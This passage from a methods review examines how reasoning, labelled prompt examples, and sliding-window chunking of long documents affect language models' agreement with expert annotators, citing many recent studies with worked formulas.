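McLaren and colleagues' results with standard prompts and no examples have the same limitation, because the two strongest models, GPT OSS and Qwen 3, were both reasoning models but also the two newest. The effect of reasoning on energy use was clearer, with DeepSeek R1 using about twenty times as much energy as Llama 3.1, a model of the same size.

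### The direct answer may already contain reasoning

To measure what reasoning adds, a researcher needs labels produced without it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show that such labels are hard to get just by asking the model for a direct answer. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from working through the problem in its "direct" answer.

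They obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. They tested 29 open-weight models, six larger ones and a commercial model on mathematics, logic and questions that combine several facts. Even when the instruction forbade any working "under any circumstances", the 29 models exceeded 16 tokens in a third of their answers to the mathematics questions.

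On competition mathematics, requested answers that ran long were right 38.0% of the time. Forced answers to the same questions were right 17.7% of the time, and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%. The requested answers therefore already had much of the benefit of reasoning. For the most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode switched off, chain-of-thought improved accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 points over requested ones.

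A simple calculation roughly accounts for the difference. If w is the share of requested answers that run long, and those answers are about as good as chain-of-thought answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

Qwen4-Max had w = 0.79, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. In about one in five pairs of models, switching from one kind of direct answer to the other also changed which model gained more.

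These experiments did not involve annotation, but the same problem seems to affect labelling studies. Guo and colleagues report each method's F1 per token, so dividing F1 by that figure gives the total tokens each model used. The four models below gave direct answers of very different lengths on the news-topic task.

| Model | Tokens for direct answers, as a share of tokens with chain-of-thought | F1, direct | F1, chain-of-thought |
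|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 7% | 0.848 | 0.869 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18% | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 0.879 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.853 | 0.847 |

The token counts include the texts being labeled, which are the same for every model. Gemini still used about 29 times as many tokens as Kimi to give direct answers, so it must have produced far more than a one-word label. Chain-of-thought prompting helped the two models with the shortest direct answers and slightly hurt the two with the longest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if the two with the longest answers were already reasoning without being prompted to.

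The clinical comparison has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues told the models to return only the final answer, but DeepSeek-R1 still reasons before it answers. Its loss of 2.1 points therefore measures the effect of asking for more reasoning, and does not show that it would label better without reasoning.

Researchers comparing direct answers with reasoned ones can easily check whether the direct answers contain only a label. A label is a few tokens long, so a much longer answer contains something else. If a model hides its reasoning, researchers can check the number of output tokens on the bill instead. If the model supports it, they can also write the start of the reply and restrict the rest to the permitted labels, though this may change how some models answer.

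The strongest models are becoming impossible to test without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Among the labelling studies that compare reasoning conditions, the newest model with a stated release date is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its small gains from reasoning, and the losses seen in older models, may not apply to the models of late 2026. For those, the practical choice is often how much reasoning to use, and Kim and colleagues compared different amounts with GPT-5.

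### Why reasoning can make labels worse

McLaren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that extended reasoning led DeepSeek R1 to second-guess correct judgements. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives some indirect support. When models changed a right answer to a wrong one after thinking longer, 67.5% of the changes appeared to involve genuine reconsideration. The paper tested open-weight models on mathematics and science questions and does not establish the cause. Simple labelling tasks might be more vulnerable, because a first impression is usually right and further thought is more likely to spoil it than correct it.

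Tseng and colleagues speculate that models misread specialised guidelines, so further reasoning builds on the misunderstanding. For example, a model might treat an incidental phrase in a rule as a strict requirement and reject texts that an expert would accept. They did not test this, and the gains that Kim and colleagues found with specialised biomedical guidelines are evidence against it as a general explanation. Newer models may understand guidelines better than the 2024 models that lost accuracy.

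Wu and colleagues tested a third explanation, that the reasoning drifts away from the text. They sorted cases by the length of the reasoning and found that GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% for the shortest to 15% for the longest. Hard cases tend to get longer reasoning, which could explain the growing loss, but scores without reasoning fell much less on the same cases. They also extracted medical concepts from each clinical text and from the model's reasoning about it. The loss was smaller when the reasoning covered more of the concepts in the text. Both results are consistent with drift, but they are correlations. Misunderstanding a note may cause a model to write at length and miss the main concepts, without the length causing the error.

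Some losses may come from the format of the answer. A model that writes a long analysis has more chances to end without a usable label, and researchers who count unreadable answers as wrong will record these failures as poor judgement. Reporting the share of unreadable answers for each prompt would separate the two problems.

Researchers could test second-guessing more directly by recording two labels from the same model for each text, one forced without reasoning and one given after it. Experts would then judge the texts where the labels differ, without knowing which label came first. Researchers could also read the reasoning on those texts to see whether the model abandoned a sound first judgement, misapplied a rule or invented a detail. The remedy would be less reasoning in the first case, a clearer codebook in the second, and an instruction to quote the passage that supports the label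 in the third.

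## Do labelled examples in the prompt help?

Labelled examples have helped some models a great deal, but several of the strongest models have done slightly worse with them. Some of the largest gains came on a task where models used the scale very differently from the experts until the prompt included examples the experts had labelled. Examples can also cause errors, because their order and the mix of labels among them can change a model's answers.

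### What an example shows that a rule leaves open

In the student-goal rubric, a goal scores 1 rather than 2 if it leaves vague terms without a description or a boundary. This wording supports either score when a student plans to prepare for Friday's tutorial by reading all the materials. One annotator could call "materials" vague and score the goal 1. Another could score it 2, arguing that the materials for one tutorial form a fixed list that anyone can look up, so the term already has a boundary.

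In the rubric's sample answers, this goal gets a 1, and a version that specifies the five articles assigned on the course site gets a 2. The two answers differ in a single phrase, so an annotator can see that the student has to state how much there is to read. Fang and colleagues attach a reason to each example's score. Without it, a model could learn from the same pair to give longer answers higher scores.

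Examples also show the model which labels exist and what an answer looks like. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that this information accounted for most of the benefit in 12 models of the time, including GPT-3. Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced performance. The tasks were ordinary classification and multiple-choice questions, which the models could probably do without learning a new definition, so the result is weaker evidence about codebooks that give familiar words an unusual meaning. Structured output now handles the format, which removes one of the original reasons for including examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples mainly helped strong models format their answers to mathematics questions, and that prompts without examples usually did as well or better.

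### The mix of labels among the examples

A model can also take the examples as a hint about how common each label is. A simple way to picture this is that the examples multiply the odds the model gives to a label:

odds of "yes" with examples = c × odds of "yes" without them

If c is 2, a text with a 40% probability of "yes" moves to 57% and changes its label, while a text at 5% moves only to about 10% and keeps its label. The hint therefore matters most for borderline texts, which researchers usually add examples to clarify.

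*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed that GPT-3 leaned towards the most common label among its examples, and tests whether the same thing happens when a model judges answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The answers stayed the same while the four examples in the prompt changed. Two people labelled 200 of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. By these labels, 56.5% of the answers were acceptable.

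| Examples in the prompt | Answers the model accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

On a second dataset, the mostly-yes examples raised the model's acceptance rate to 83%, compared with 63.5% in the human standard. Mostly-no examples had almost no effect on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards accepting, so the mostly-yes examples changed many borderline answers to yes. They did not record the model's probabilities, which would have let them test this explanation. Only one set of examples had a yes majority, and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

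Balanced examples corrected the model's overall acceptance rate but left many individual labels wrong. With the second balanced set, the model accepted 55% of answers, close to the human figure, because it wrongly accepted nearly as many answers as it wrongly rejected. It still disagreed with the human standard on 69 of the 200.

Other recent results differ by model and task. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, reports that when prompts included four examples of positive or negative sentiment, larger models and those trained to follow instructions leaned less towards the majority label. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that models that read medical images diagnosed a malignant skin lesion or a collapsed lung more often when more of the examples showed one, and that the relationship was nearly linear.

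*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) covers a harder task, inferring how students prefer to learn from what they write. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly labelled 112 of 114 "sensing" learners but none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 75% it would get by always answering "sensing". The examples strengthened its preference for the common label here and reversed its preference on another pair of learning styles. Learning styles may leave few traces in a dialogue, in which case the model has to rely mostly on its existing bias towards certain labels.

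When a class is rare, neither proportional nor balanced examples are a safe default. If one text in ten is a protest report, examples in the true proportion would show the model very few protests, while equal numbers would make protests look common. Balanced examples worked in Ahmad and colleagues' study, but the true shares there were close to balanced, at 57% and 64%. A team can check its prompt by comparing the shares of development texts that the model and the expert label as protests.

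### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, cited by Ahmad and colleagues, found in 2022 that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30 points.

The order of examples still matters in newer models, though typical effects are smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on classification and mathematics questions, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied almost as much between orders (a standard deviation of 2.0 points) as between sets (2.3 points). With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders would usually be about 6 points apart.

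The two most recent models were no less sensitive to the order of the examples than the rest. The standard deviation between orders was 1.6 points for Gemma 3 27B and 2.3 for GPT-5 Nano. Users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5 models, so some of Nano's variation may come from randomness between runs. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models. *SMMILE* (2025), a test of medical models that read images and text, also reports a recency bias, in which the last examples influence the answer most.

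Li, Wang and colleagues then tested up to 128 orders of the examples on labelled texts and kept the best one, which came close to the best possible result on new texts. The benefit levelled off at about 250 labelled texts, which is more than many projects can set aside. The best order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another. On a development set of 50 texts, a single text changes the score by two percentage points, so a small team cannot identify the best order this way. It can mix the labels so that the last few examples do not all have the same one, fix the order, and run a few other orders to see how many of the model's labels change.

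### How many examples, and from where

There is little direct evidence on how many examples an annotator model needs. McLaren and colleagues review research suggesting that the quality and representativeness of examples matter more than their number. For the student-goal rubric, three examples would cover each score once, and a few more could show both sides of the boundary between 1 and 2.

Examples from the codebook take the least work to obtain, because human annotators have already used them and they need no additional labels. But they may not resemble the texts to be labelled. The rubric's sample answers are single sentences, while the model has to score whole dialogues in which students add details, change their plans and answer several questions.

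Examples of hard cases show where the boundary between labels lies. In McLaren and colleagues' comparison, the coders for the climate task developed their examples over several rounds of labelling to clarify points on which they kept disagreeing. Examples helped more models on this task than on the other three, whose codebooks the team had reconstructed from published papers. McLaren and colleagues attribute the difference to the climate task's sequence of three questions. The quality of the examples may also have contributed, but the study cannot separate the two explanations.

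A prompt with too many hard cases can mislead a model even if every label is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of positive and negative sentences. They replaced some with sentences in which an added negation reversed the meaning, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", and changed the labels to match. The more of these the prompt contained, the worse the models did on ordinary sentences, and some did worse than with no examples at all. The models ranged from Llama 2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and the effect was larger in smaller ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the models treated reversal as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary sentences too. A few hard cases among typical texts should carry less of this risk.

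Researchers can also choose different examples for each text by searching a pool of labelled texts for similar ones. In *Goldsmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark the names of people, organisations and places in texts in 52 languages. F1 was 0.817 with similar examples and 0.792 with ten random ones. Some of the advantage may come from finding examples in the same language as the text.

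*Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open models could identify the accurate and informative words in picture descriptions spoken by people with brain injuries. Results did not differ significantly between prompts with examples chosen for each passage and prompts with a fixed set of examples.

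Similarity search also makes the annotator harder to describe and check, because each text gets its own prompt and the mix of labels among the examples varies. For a text about a peaceful street festival, the search might retrieve mostly protest reports because they also mention crowds and closed roads, which could bias the model toward answering "protest".

### How much examples change agreement

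McLaren and colleagues ran their six open-weight models with and without the codebook's examples, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Adding the examples helped DeepSeek R1 most, raising its F1 by about 0.05 on average and from 0.39 to 0.68 on the climate task. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gained slightly, and Gemma 3 hardly changed. GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two strongest models without examples, lost about 0.04 and 0.03 respectively.

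DeepSeek R1 may have gained partly because examples made its answers easier for the software to read. Without examples, it often did not follow the required output format and used more energy. If the software could not read many of those answers, the rise from 0.39 to 0.68 would overstate how much the model's judgement improved.

It is less clear why the two strongest models did worse with examples. Several models declined slightly on the task with eight speech topics, and McLaren and colleagues suggest that the definitions already gave the models enough information and the examples added noise. They advise testing a model without examples first and adding them only if the result is unsatisfactory.

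Calderon and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They added four random examples to the prompt, each with the annotators' majority label, and report better results for nearly all of their models. They compared models by average advantage probability, a measure from their alt-test. Across four models and five datasets, examples raised this probability in 14 cases and lowered it in six. Chain-of-thought prompting raised it in nine, lowered it in nine and left two unchanged. A majority vote over several models and prompts did no better than examples alone.

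Most of the improvement came from one dataset, in which experts rated summaries.

| Model | Summary ratings, no examples | Summary ratings, four examples | Average change on the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.82 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.76 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

The experts gave most summaries the top score for consistency, but most models did so only about 30% of the time. Examples moved the models' scores towards the experts' by hinting at how common the top score was. A model can benefit from this hint without getting better at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. On the other four datasets, GPT-4o did slightly worse with examples on average, much like the strongest models in McLaren and colleagues' study.

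Both studies tested examples only on models that are now old. The evidence gives little reason to expect a large gain for a strong model with a full codebook, so it is worth testing whether examples help before relying on them.

### Examples compared with better rules

Researchers can also improve a prompt by writing better rules. Kim and colleagues compared three prompts on biomedical abstracts: a minimal prompt, the original guidelines for human annotators, and a version of those guidelines that the model had revised. The table gives F1 on 100 abstracts from each of two datasets.

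| Dataset and model | Minimal prompt | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease, GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease, DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR, GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR, DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The original guidelines helped far more on NCBI Disease than on BC5CDR, probably because NCBI Disease's categories are harder to guess. They include "disease class", "specific disease" and "modifier", whereas BC5CDR has only chemicals and diseases.

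To revise the guidelines, Kim and colleagues had the model label ten other documents and grouped its errors by type. For the most common type, the model compared the errors with correct cases, wrote a general rule with a condition and an exception, and inserted it into the guidelines. They repeated this until the score on the ten documents stopped improving.

In one case, GPT-5 kept missing conditions, such as anaemia and rash, that appeared in lists of symptoms. Under the new rule, it had to mark each item in such a list, except for general terms such as "symptoms". This reduced such misses in the ten documents from seven to one but added some false positives. The small gains on the 100 new abstracts were statistically significant for Gemini on every dataset but not for DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues warn that ten documents may not contain all the common kinds of error.

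Li, Zhang and colleagues more directly compared rewriting the definition with adding examples. Their system, Goldsmith, used 15 expert-labelled texts to revise a short definition until the model labelled 14 of the 15 correctly. On separate texts, the revised definition raised F1 only from 0.724 to 0.728. Adding similar examples from the 15 texts raised it to 0.740.

Adding labelled texts to the pool produced a much larger gain. F1 reached 0.817 once the pool included corrected labels for 193 texts that a model had flagged as likely errors. The same system scored 0.666 with the original definition, which Li, Zhang and colleagues take as evidence for the revised one. The 0.666 is hard to interpret, because the original definition had scored 0.724 with no examples or corrections. The examples may have conflicted with a vague definition, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

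These results suggest writing the codebook first. A rule can cover many texts, including kinds that no example shows. Examples are better for distinctions that people recognise but struggle to state. Revising the rules against labelled texts has given small gains, as adding examples often has.

### What examples cost

Every expert-labelled text that goes into the prompt is one fewer for checking the model. Pittman and colleagues had 16 labelled transcripts and set aside five for examples, which left 11 for evaluation. With examples, their three usable models reached an average F1 of 0.78 to 0.82. Because 63% of the words were informative, a program that labelled every word informative would have scored about 0.77. With so few transcripts left, it is difficult to tell how much the models had learned.

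Putting examples of a rare class in the prompt can use up a large share of that class's labels. If 10% of news reports describe protests, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 protest reports. Using three of them as examples takes only 1% of the labels but about 10% of the protest reports, leaving fewer for estimating recall.

Examples also make every request longer. By Fang and colleagues' rule of thumb, six dialogues of 200 words would add roughly 1,400 to 1,800 tokens to each request, or at least 14 million tokens when labelling 10,000 dialogues.

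Test texts should not serve as examples, because the model can copy their labels from the prompt. Suppose a model labels 80% of new dialogues correctly, and six of the 75 test dialogues are also examples in its prompt. If it copies those six labels, its measured accuracy rises to about 82%. The increase can be much larger when examples are chosen by similarity search. If the pool of examples contains the test texts, the most similar example for each one is the text itself, and a model could score close to 100% without applying the codebook.

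Near-copies cause the same problem. Several newspapers may print the same news agency report, and one copy may end up in the example pool and another in the test set. Researchers should therefore keep all versions of a text together, in either the pool or the test set, before they choose any examples.

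## How are long documents divided up for labelling?

A tweet or a student's study goal is short enough for a model to label whole, but interviews, contracts, court judgments and the transcripts of AI agents are much longer. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used 21 interviews with gun-violence survivors that averaged about 11,500 words each. Many current models accept inputs several times that length, so a researcher can either give the model the whole document or cut it into pieces, have the model label each piece, and combine the labels.

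### Why a document that fits can still be labelled badly

A model may find the right passage in a long input and still answer worse than it would on a short one. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated essays between a problem and the question about it. They stretched the input for Llama 3.1 8B to 30,000 tokens, about a quarter of the longest input the model accepts. It could still copy out the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice items, but its accuracy on those items fell by 24%.

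Larger models of the time mostly lost less. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on the multiple-choice test. Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics and lost 4 on the multiple-choice test. Claude 3.5 was the exception, losing 68 points on the multiple-choice test.

The filler may have caused some of these losses. Liu (2026) found in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that blank spaces lowered a small model's multiple-choice accuracy from 59% to 36% at about 4,000 tokens, while ordinary irrelevant text lowered it only to 57.5%. In the main experiment, five models of up to 3 billion parameters had to recall a four-digit code from a long input. In the strongest case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 96% or better with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when Liu filled the same space with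 statements in the same format as the correct one, some of which gave a different code for the same item.

The way models distribute attention suggests why. A model gives each earlier token a score, s, and the share of attention that goes to the relevant passage is

a = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the passage and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the passage scores 5. A thousand unrelated tokens that score −5 leave it with 96% of the attention, but five near-copies that score 4.5 leave it with 25%. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in Liu's models' losses, and the length of the input explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not intervene on attention, so this is a correlation, and it comes from one artificial task and small models.

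If the same holds for labelling, a model is most likely to mislabel documents with many passages that resemble the evidence. A long report on a protest in May might also mention a cancelled march, a rally abroad and a riot ten years earlier. A model that reads the whole report at once has to distinguish the protest from these other events.

There is less direct evidence on labelling. In all eight set-ups in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), the transcripts that models coded correctly were on average 41 to 92 tokens shorter than those they coded incorrectly. Short transcripts may also be easier to code for reasons other than their length. For one theme, covariance, the correctly coded transcripts were longer in some set-ups, possibly because the evidence for it builds up over a longer answer.

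Documents sometimes have to be divided because the model's output would otherwise be too long. Pittman and colleagues needed a label for every word of a picture description. The model's answer for 16 words took about 350 tokens, not counting its reasoning, so they sent the transcripts in chunks of at most 16 tokens.

### The arithmetic of a sliding window

A sliding window is a stretch of fixed length w that moves through the document in steps of length s. If s is smaller than w, neighbouring windows share w − s tokens, which is the overlap. A document of length L that is longer than one window needs

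number of windows = (L − w) / s, rounded up, + 1

For a document of 12,000 tokens with a window length of w = 2,000 and a stride of s = 1,500, (12,000 − 2,000) / 1,500 is 6.67, which rounds up to 7, and adding 1 gives 8 windows. The windows start at tokens 0, 1,500, 3,000 and so on up to 10,500. The last one has only 1,500 tokens. A team can leave that window short or move it back to start at 10,000, but should do the same for every document.

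| Window (w) | Step (s) | Overlap | Windows for 12,000 tokens | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 6 | 12,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 8 | 15,500 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 16 | 15,750 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 15,000 |

When consecutive windows overlap, any passage no longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one of them, even if a cut falls within it. An overlap of 500 tokens is therefore enough for a long paragraph. The researcher should base the overlap on the length of the evidence that the codebook requires, rather than use a fixed percentage.

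The token counts in the table leave out the codebook, which is sent with every window. With a 3,000-token codebook, eight windows total 39,500 tokens, compared with 15,000 for the whole document in one request.

Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, cut contracts into equal chunks, then add a bridging chunk for each neighbouring pair, made of the second half of one and the first half of the next. This turns six chunks into eleven and is equivalent to a sliding window whose step is half its length.

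### Combining the labels

The windows produce several labels, and the study usually needs one for the document. The right rule depends on what the criterion asks.

| Rule | How it works | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any window | The document gets the label if at least one window does | Something that needs to occur only once, such as a protest | False alarms multiply |
| Majority | The document gets the label that most windows have | A quality that runs through the text, such as tone | Misses evidence that sits in one or two windows |
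| Averaged probabilities | The researcher averages the model's probabilities and applies a threshold | The same, and passages that several windows contain | Dilutes strong evidence |
| Centre only | Each passage takes its label from the window in which it lies farthest from an edge | Labels for single passages | Needs another rule to produce a document label |

Suppose a document is split into eight windows and only one contains a protest. The model gives that window a protest probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.03. The average is 0.145, so averaging with a threshold of 0.5 labels the document "no protest", as does a majority vote. The document is labelled correctly only under the any-window rule, which counts it as a protest if at least one window passes the threshold.

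That rule has a cost. If the model wrongly flags a share f of the windows that contain nothing, and its errors are independent, the share of clean documents of k windows that it flags is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a document is flagged whenever any of its windows is, a false-positive rate of 2% per window flags 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of clean documents with 20 windows. If one document in ten contains a protest and the model finds 95% of those, only 24% of the flagged documents are genuine. Longer windows reduce the number of chances for a false alarm. At the same 2% rate, the 12,000-token document has an 8% chance of a false alarm with four windows and 28% with sixteen. This comparison somewhat favours long windows, though, because a model may make more errors on them.

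Real errors are not independent. A model that misapplies a rule may flag many windows of one document and none of another, so the same number of wrong windows affects fewer clean documents. If each document's windows were either all right or all wrong, the false-alarm rate for documents would also be 2%. The true rate lies between 2% and 33%, and a team can find it only by counting false alarms on whole documents that experts have labelled as clean.

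One remedy is to require two flagged windows, which cuts the share of clean documents flagged from 33% to 6%. It also misses documents with a single relevant passage, unless that passage lies where two windows overlap. Another remedy is to have the model or a person reread each flagged window with more of the text around it. If the second reading wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, independently of the first, about 4% of clean documents would remain flagged. The same model may well repeat its mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. With either remedy, it helps if the experts mark the passage that justifies each label, because the team can then see which window was mislabelled.

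### Measured effects of chunking

*Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban Systems Management* (Rodriguez, Sanan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of chunking for labelling. Three non-specialist researchers read ten papers about digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems) and recorded which of 17 characteristics each paper discussed. Three OpenAI models labelled the same papers with the same codebook, using either the whole paper or non-overlapping 500-word chunks, with the chunk labels combined by the any-window rule. The team ran each set-up 15 times and kept the most common answer.

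| Model | Accuracy, whole paper | Accuracy, chunks | Recall, whole paper | Recall, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 88% | 77% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| o1-mini | 72% | 87% | 72% | 95% |

The human coders answered "yes" in 86% of cases, so a program that always said "yes" would have scored 86%, with perfect recall. The apparent improvement from chunking, which left precision near 90%, may therefore be misleading. The cases where the characteristic was absent are a better test of the method, and the chunked GPT-4o was right on only 48% of them and o1-mini on 45%. These were the lowest rates of any set-up, although with only about 24 such cases the differences were not statistically significant.

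The any-window rule predicts this pattern. For an 8,000-word paper split into 16 chunks, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% per chunk would flag 52% of the absent characteristics. Part of that rate may not come from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues turned the written answers into labels by searching for phrases such as "is mentioned", and in a check on 510 whole-paper answers, the search wrongly labelled five as "yes". An error rate of 1% per answer grows to about 15% over 16 chunks.

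Chunking brought the models' labels closer to those of the human coders. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth coder lowered Fleiss's kappa from 0.43 for the three human coders to 0.41 when it labelled papers in chunks, and to 0.32 when it labelled whole papers. However, the study is small, and none of its models is current.

The interview study by Zhu and colleagues is close to labelling, but the models had to invent codes rather than apply a codebook. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, either the full interview or chunks of at most 256 tokens. Chunks that paired each question with its answer captured 32 percentage points more of the human coders' themes than full interviews did, but the codes from full interviews were relevant 12 points more often. The pairs produced up to 16,000 codes and the full interviews as few as 98. The researchers counted a theme as captured if any code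 was similar enough to it, so with thousands of codes, some will match by luck.

Studies of related tasks add a little about window settings:

- **Names in text.** In *Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* (2026), a small model trained to mark names in Marathi scored about 0.89 in macro F1 with windows of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens, and the differences stayed below one point. Recognising a name takes only a few words of context, and the test documents consisted of repeated or joined sentences, so there was no long-range context to lose. The overlap was 25% throughout.
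- **Legal search.** In *NitiBench* (2025), a test of question answering on Thai law, lengthening the chunks from 212 to 250 characters cut the share of uncovered legal sections from 49% to 43%. More overlap also left fewer sections cut.
- **Contract questions.** Klem and Al got their best answers from Qwen-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a chunk size of 1,000. They had written their prompts using contracts of up to 1,000 words, which may have favoured that size.

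These results don't support a standard window length for annotation. Larger models mostly lost less on long inputs than small ones, but one large model, Claude 3.5, lost 68 points on one test. A team with a strong current model can reasonably try the whole document first, as long as it compares the result with windows on the same expert-labelled documents. The window length, overlap and merging rule can also be tuned to a few labels, just like the wording of the prompt.

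### What windows lose

Dividing a document into windows can separate a passage from the text that explains it. For example, "The march went ahead anyway" is evidence of a protest only if the reader knows which march it was, which may be stated 3,000 tokens earlier. Similarly, a contract may define a term in one clause and use it in another. Klem and Al's bridging chunks rejoin only neighbouring chunks, so they cannot help when the explanation is far away.

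Short chunks can leave out context needed to label even a single word. Under Pittman and colleagues' criteria, a word is not informative if the speaker is repeating something. Their models received only 16 tokens at a time, so the input would not show that the speaker had mentioned the cat in the tree a minute earlier. The models marked too many words as informative. The missing context may be one reason, but the researchers did not compare other chunk sizes.

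Some criteria concern the whole document and can't be judged from a single window, such as its main topic, whether the conclusion follows from the argument, and whether the author ever mentions the police. If the author never mentions the police, one wrong "yes" in any window makes the final answer wrong. A student's goal can also change during the dialogue, so the window with the vague first version and the window with the precise final one deserve different scores.

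A running summary restores some of the context. After each window, the model writes a few lines on what has happened so far, which go into the next request. That request might begin with a note that the city banned a march planned for 4 May. But the model writes each summary before processing the later text, so it may leave out details that matter there, and an error in an early summary reaches every later window. The model also has to process the windows one after another.

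Alternatively, the researcher can feed the chunks into one conversation. The earlier chunks then stay in the input, which grows with each turn. For eight chunks of 1,500 tokens, the model processes a total of 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 54,000 tokens, not counting its own replies. By the last turn, the input again contains the whole document, with all the rival passages, as well as the model's earlier labels, which may influence the later ones.

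Simpler measures can help. Every window can include the document's title, date and list of defined terms. Cuts can fall between paragraphs or speakers' turns, and interview questions can stay with their answers. For criteria about the whole document, the model can first copy out the relevant sentences and then label the document from those. This follows Du and colleagues, who propose having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem. Their method raised GPT-4o's scores on a test of long inputs by up to 4%. None of the labelling studies above compared any of these measures with plain windows.

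### Agreement on marked passages

Annotators of long documents often mark the passages that meet a criterion, so each annotator decides how many passages there are and where they begin and end. Whole-text measures such as Cohen's kappa instead need a fixed list of items that both annotators have labelled. For example, if an expert marks words 101 to 140 of a 1,000-word report and the model marks words 111 to 150, their passages overlap by 30 words.

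| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact match of start and end | F1 = 0 |
| Any overlap counts as a match | F1 = 1 |
| Credit for the share of the passage that overlaps | F1 = 0.75 |
| Kappa over single words, marked or unmarked | 0.74 |

All four are defensible, so a paper has to state which it used. If categories matter, a stricter version gives credit only when the two annotators also chose the same category. Kappa over single words depends on how much unmarked text surrounds the passage. In a 200-word report, the same two passages would give a kappa of 0.69. Kappa over single words also does not distinguish one long passage from two short adjacent ones.

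Two families of measures score passages directly and correct for chance. *On the reliability of unitizing textual continua* (Krippendorff, Mathet and Bouvry, 2016) develops unitizing alpha into several versions. Unitizing alpha keeps the form 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ but treats the text as a continuous line and compares the stretches where annotators' passages intersect. Gamma, from *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma for Inter-annotator Agreement Measure and Alignment*, first pairs one annotator's passages with the other's, choosing the pairing with the least total "disorder", a penalty for differences in position and category. It then compares that disorder with the amount expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and there is no lower limit. Because gamma pairs passages before scoring them, two that are close together but don't touch can still count as partial agreement.

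Gamma is undefined when one annotator marks nothing. For such texts, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, use a separate score, 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of passages the other annotator marked. The score is 1 if neither marked anything and 0.25 if one marked three passages.

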